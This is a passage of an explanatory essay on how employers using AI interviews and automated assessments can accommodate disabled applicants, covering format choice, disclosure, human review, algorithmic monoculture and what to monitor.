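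The choice to type is more private when more applicants without a barrier also make it. Suppose 240 of the 300 applicants with a barrier choose to type. If 20 percent of the other 9,700 do too, 11 percent of those who type have a barrier, and a manager can infer little from the choice. If only 2 percent of the others type, 55 percent of those who type have a barrier. An employer can protect applicants like Ruth by presenting typing as an ordinary option and mentioning advantages that appeal to everyone, such as being able to answer on a noisy train.

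Employers can infer something about applicants from the interview format they choose, even when the choice has nothing to do with disability. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* discusses the choice as a possible "invisible signal" to employers. Hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision would remove most of that risk.

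Offering a choice can also take a lot of staff time. Nearly four in five applicants who had the option chose the AI interviewer, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. At that rate, about 2,000 in 10,000 applicants would want a human, and interviewing them for 20 minutes each would take 667 hours, four times as long as reviewing the flags at the middle threshold. Typed answers that software can score would take much less staff time.

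The Department of Justice advises describing the test in advance, which takes almost no effort. Ruth should be told that software transcribes her answers, measures her pace and may treat a long silence as the end. Telling her only that "we use AI in our hiring process" would not help her. The description should also cover security rules. Shock and Silverman quote a blind candidate who, after stern warnings against having other applications open during an English-speaking test, closed the screen reader and paid a friend to click the buttons. If assistive software was allowed, saying so might have prevented this.

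This remedy helps people less if they don't recognise their own barrier, such as Owen with his colour-coded charts. An honest description may also deter some applicants. Several participants in Luria and colleagues' study wanted to know about the assessments so that they could avoid jobs that used them.

AFB advises employers not to ask about accommodation needs before an offer. But about half of Signal49's respondents reported disclosing after someone asked them about accommodations, so some people may not disclose if no one asks. Employers can avoid most of this conflict by asking every applicant "Which of these formats would you like?", because applicants can answer without saying whether they are disabled.

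When an applicant needs something that isn't on the menu, a separate team can handle the request and keep it from the hiring manager. The software may still need some of the information. Shock and Silverman found 12 disabled workers whose accommodations clashed with monitoring software at work, including one who took agreed breaks and was then flagged by the software for underperformance. The separate team should therefore be able to change the software's settings without passing on the reason.

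### Three positions

Supporters of using one standard procedure, with accommodation on request, can argue that it leaves applicants in control of their own medical information. Nobody guesses at a disability from a voice or gives applicants special treatment they didn't want. Applicants who don't request accommodation all face the same questions and scoring, which limits the discretion that lets human bias in. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants interviewed by AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and Chicago Booth reports that they were also more likely to stay in the job. So an employer that moved people to human interviewers whenever it had a doubt might give some of them a worse interview.

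Those are averages, and they do not show how the AI treated applicants who stammer. About 7 percent of the AI interviews also had technical problems. The procedure depends on people asking, and many don't. In Shock and Silverman's survey, 15 percent of disabled candidates (21 people) had trouble with an automated assessment other than running out of time, compared with 5 percent of nondisabled candidates (3 people). With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. No applicant could have foreseen some of the barriers reported. One candidate had to submit a video showing 270 degrees of their face, and needed a caregiver's help because they could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right.

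**Routine abstention with an alternative route.** Cen and Raghavan (2022) make the best case for this approach in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, although they do not prescribe a procedure. They argue that nobody is entitled to assume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before causing serious harm, the decision-maker should take due care to rule out that this person is an exception, and the greater the harm, the more certain the decision-maker has to be. This puts the burden of proof on the employer, which has the data, instead of on Ruth.

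Cen and Raghavan want the decision-maker to consider how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. More information about a person doesn't always help. If the software learned that Ruth stammers, it could compare her with similar applicants, but it might have only 50 of them to learn from. They also distinguish violating the right from making a mistake. An employer that rejected Ruth by tossing a coin would violate her right even if she would have been bad at the job.

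Their approach is easier to apply to bail than to hiring. A judge who is unsure can release the defendant, but an employer with 100 jobs and 10,000 applicants has to reject 9,900 people however uncertain it is. The employer can still offer an applicant another way to be assessed before rejecting her. In practice, software often can't tell when to abstain, so routine abstention without a choice of format would leave out people like Grace. Abstention could also delay the people it was supposed to help.

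**One option is to have no automated rejection.** Many of Luria and colleagues' participants, who tried an imitation of a balloon game from the vendor pymetrics, wanted employers to use digital assessments only to supplement other information, never to screen people out. The argument is strongest when many employers buy from the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all scored by pymetrics. The software did not recommend 41.8 percent of the applications, and the employers were unlikely to consider those further.

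Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce if each position's decisions were independent. Applicants would need to apply to 25 positions instead of 10 to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1 percent. The study compared racial groups and did not examine disability. But Pymetrics reused each person's game results for any application within the next 330 days, which matters a great deal to disabled applicants. If arthritis made someone look cautious in January, she would still look cautious to every client in November, whereas a human who misjudged her would affect only one application.

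*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much weight to put on who gets past screening, since getting a job is what ultimately matters. If ten employers each interview Ruth and reject her, it hardly helps her that a person read her application. But an interviewer might at least notice what the software got wrong.

The larger difficulty is the cost of human review. Each position in Bommasani and colleagues' data drew 2,404 applications on average, which they consider too many for people to review them all. Spending five minutes on each of the roughly 1,000 that the software did not recommend would take 84 hours per position. Hurried reviewers who can see the recommendation may simply repeat it, and the employer would then be paying for those hours without changing who is rejected.

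A ban on automated rejection is therefore most practical where there are few applicants or where a wrong decision does lasting harm, as in professional licensing. A more affordable rule for the support desk would let the software advance applicants on its own but require a person to review the evidence before rejecting anyone who has raised a doubt or been flagged by the detector. If applicants could also choose their format freely, this would help some people whom neither the detector nor disclosure identifies.

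### What to monitor

An employer can't tell from its written procedure whether applicants actually use it. Five measures help, and each can mislead when read alone.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Share of people who open the test but do not finish, by question and format | Some people leave because they found another job |
| Requests | Number of requests, and the share granted | A low number may mean fear, not lack of need |
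| Delays | Days from request to result, compared with ordinary applicants | The average hides the slowest cases |
| Appeals | Number of appeals, and the reasons given | People appeal only if they know what happened |
| Reversals | Share of reviews that change the score | A low share may mean good scores or passive reviewers |

People who abandon an assessment deserve particular attention because they leave no score to check. Shock and Silverman found that disabled and nondisabled candidates encountered automated tests equally often, and inferred that disabled people were not avoiding them. But they asked whether an employer had required a test, so their results can't show how many people gave up partway through. If an employer sees that 8 percent of applicants leave at the question with the moving bubbles and 1 percent leave elsewhere, it can investigate that question without knowing anyone's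 diagnosis.

The employer should compare delays with its hiring timetable. If ordinary applicants get a result in two days, those on the alternative route wait fourteen, and managers fill most jobs within ten, then most jobs are gone before anyone on the alternative route gets a result. The employer should count how many people were still waiting when it made an offer to someone else.

For appeals, Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on disparate-impact cases. The applicant first shows that the employer took too little care over whether the rule suited her. The employer can respond that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed other people too much. She can then propose a workable alternative. Ruth could hardly begin an appeal without knowing that pace affected her result, so the rejection letter should explain which parts of the assessment affected the result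 and how to ask for a review.

With the middle threshold, reviewers should change about 180 of the 665 flagged scores. If they change only ten, either the detector is worse than the employer believed or the reviewers are simply accepting the machine's scores. The employer can find out which by adding a few recordings with deliberately wrong scores. Reviewers who don't correct those scores need more time, better instructions or a screen that hides the machine's score.

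Reversals provide no information about people the detector never flagged, so the employer should also review a random sample of them to look for wrong scores. Among the 9,335 people without a flag, 120 have a wrong score, or about 1.3 percent. A sample of 300 would contain about four of these 120 on average, with only a 2 percent chance of containing none. The reviews would take 75 hours. To recognise someone like Grace, reviewers would need evidence from outside the test, such as a short work sample.
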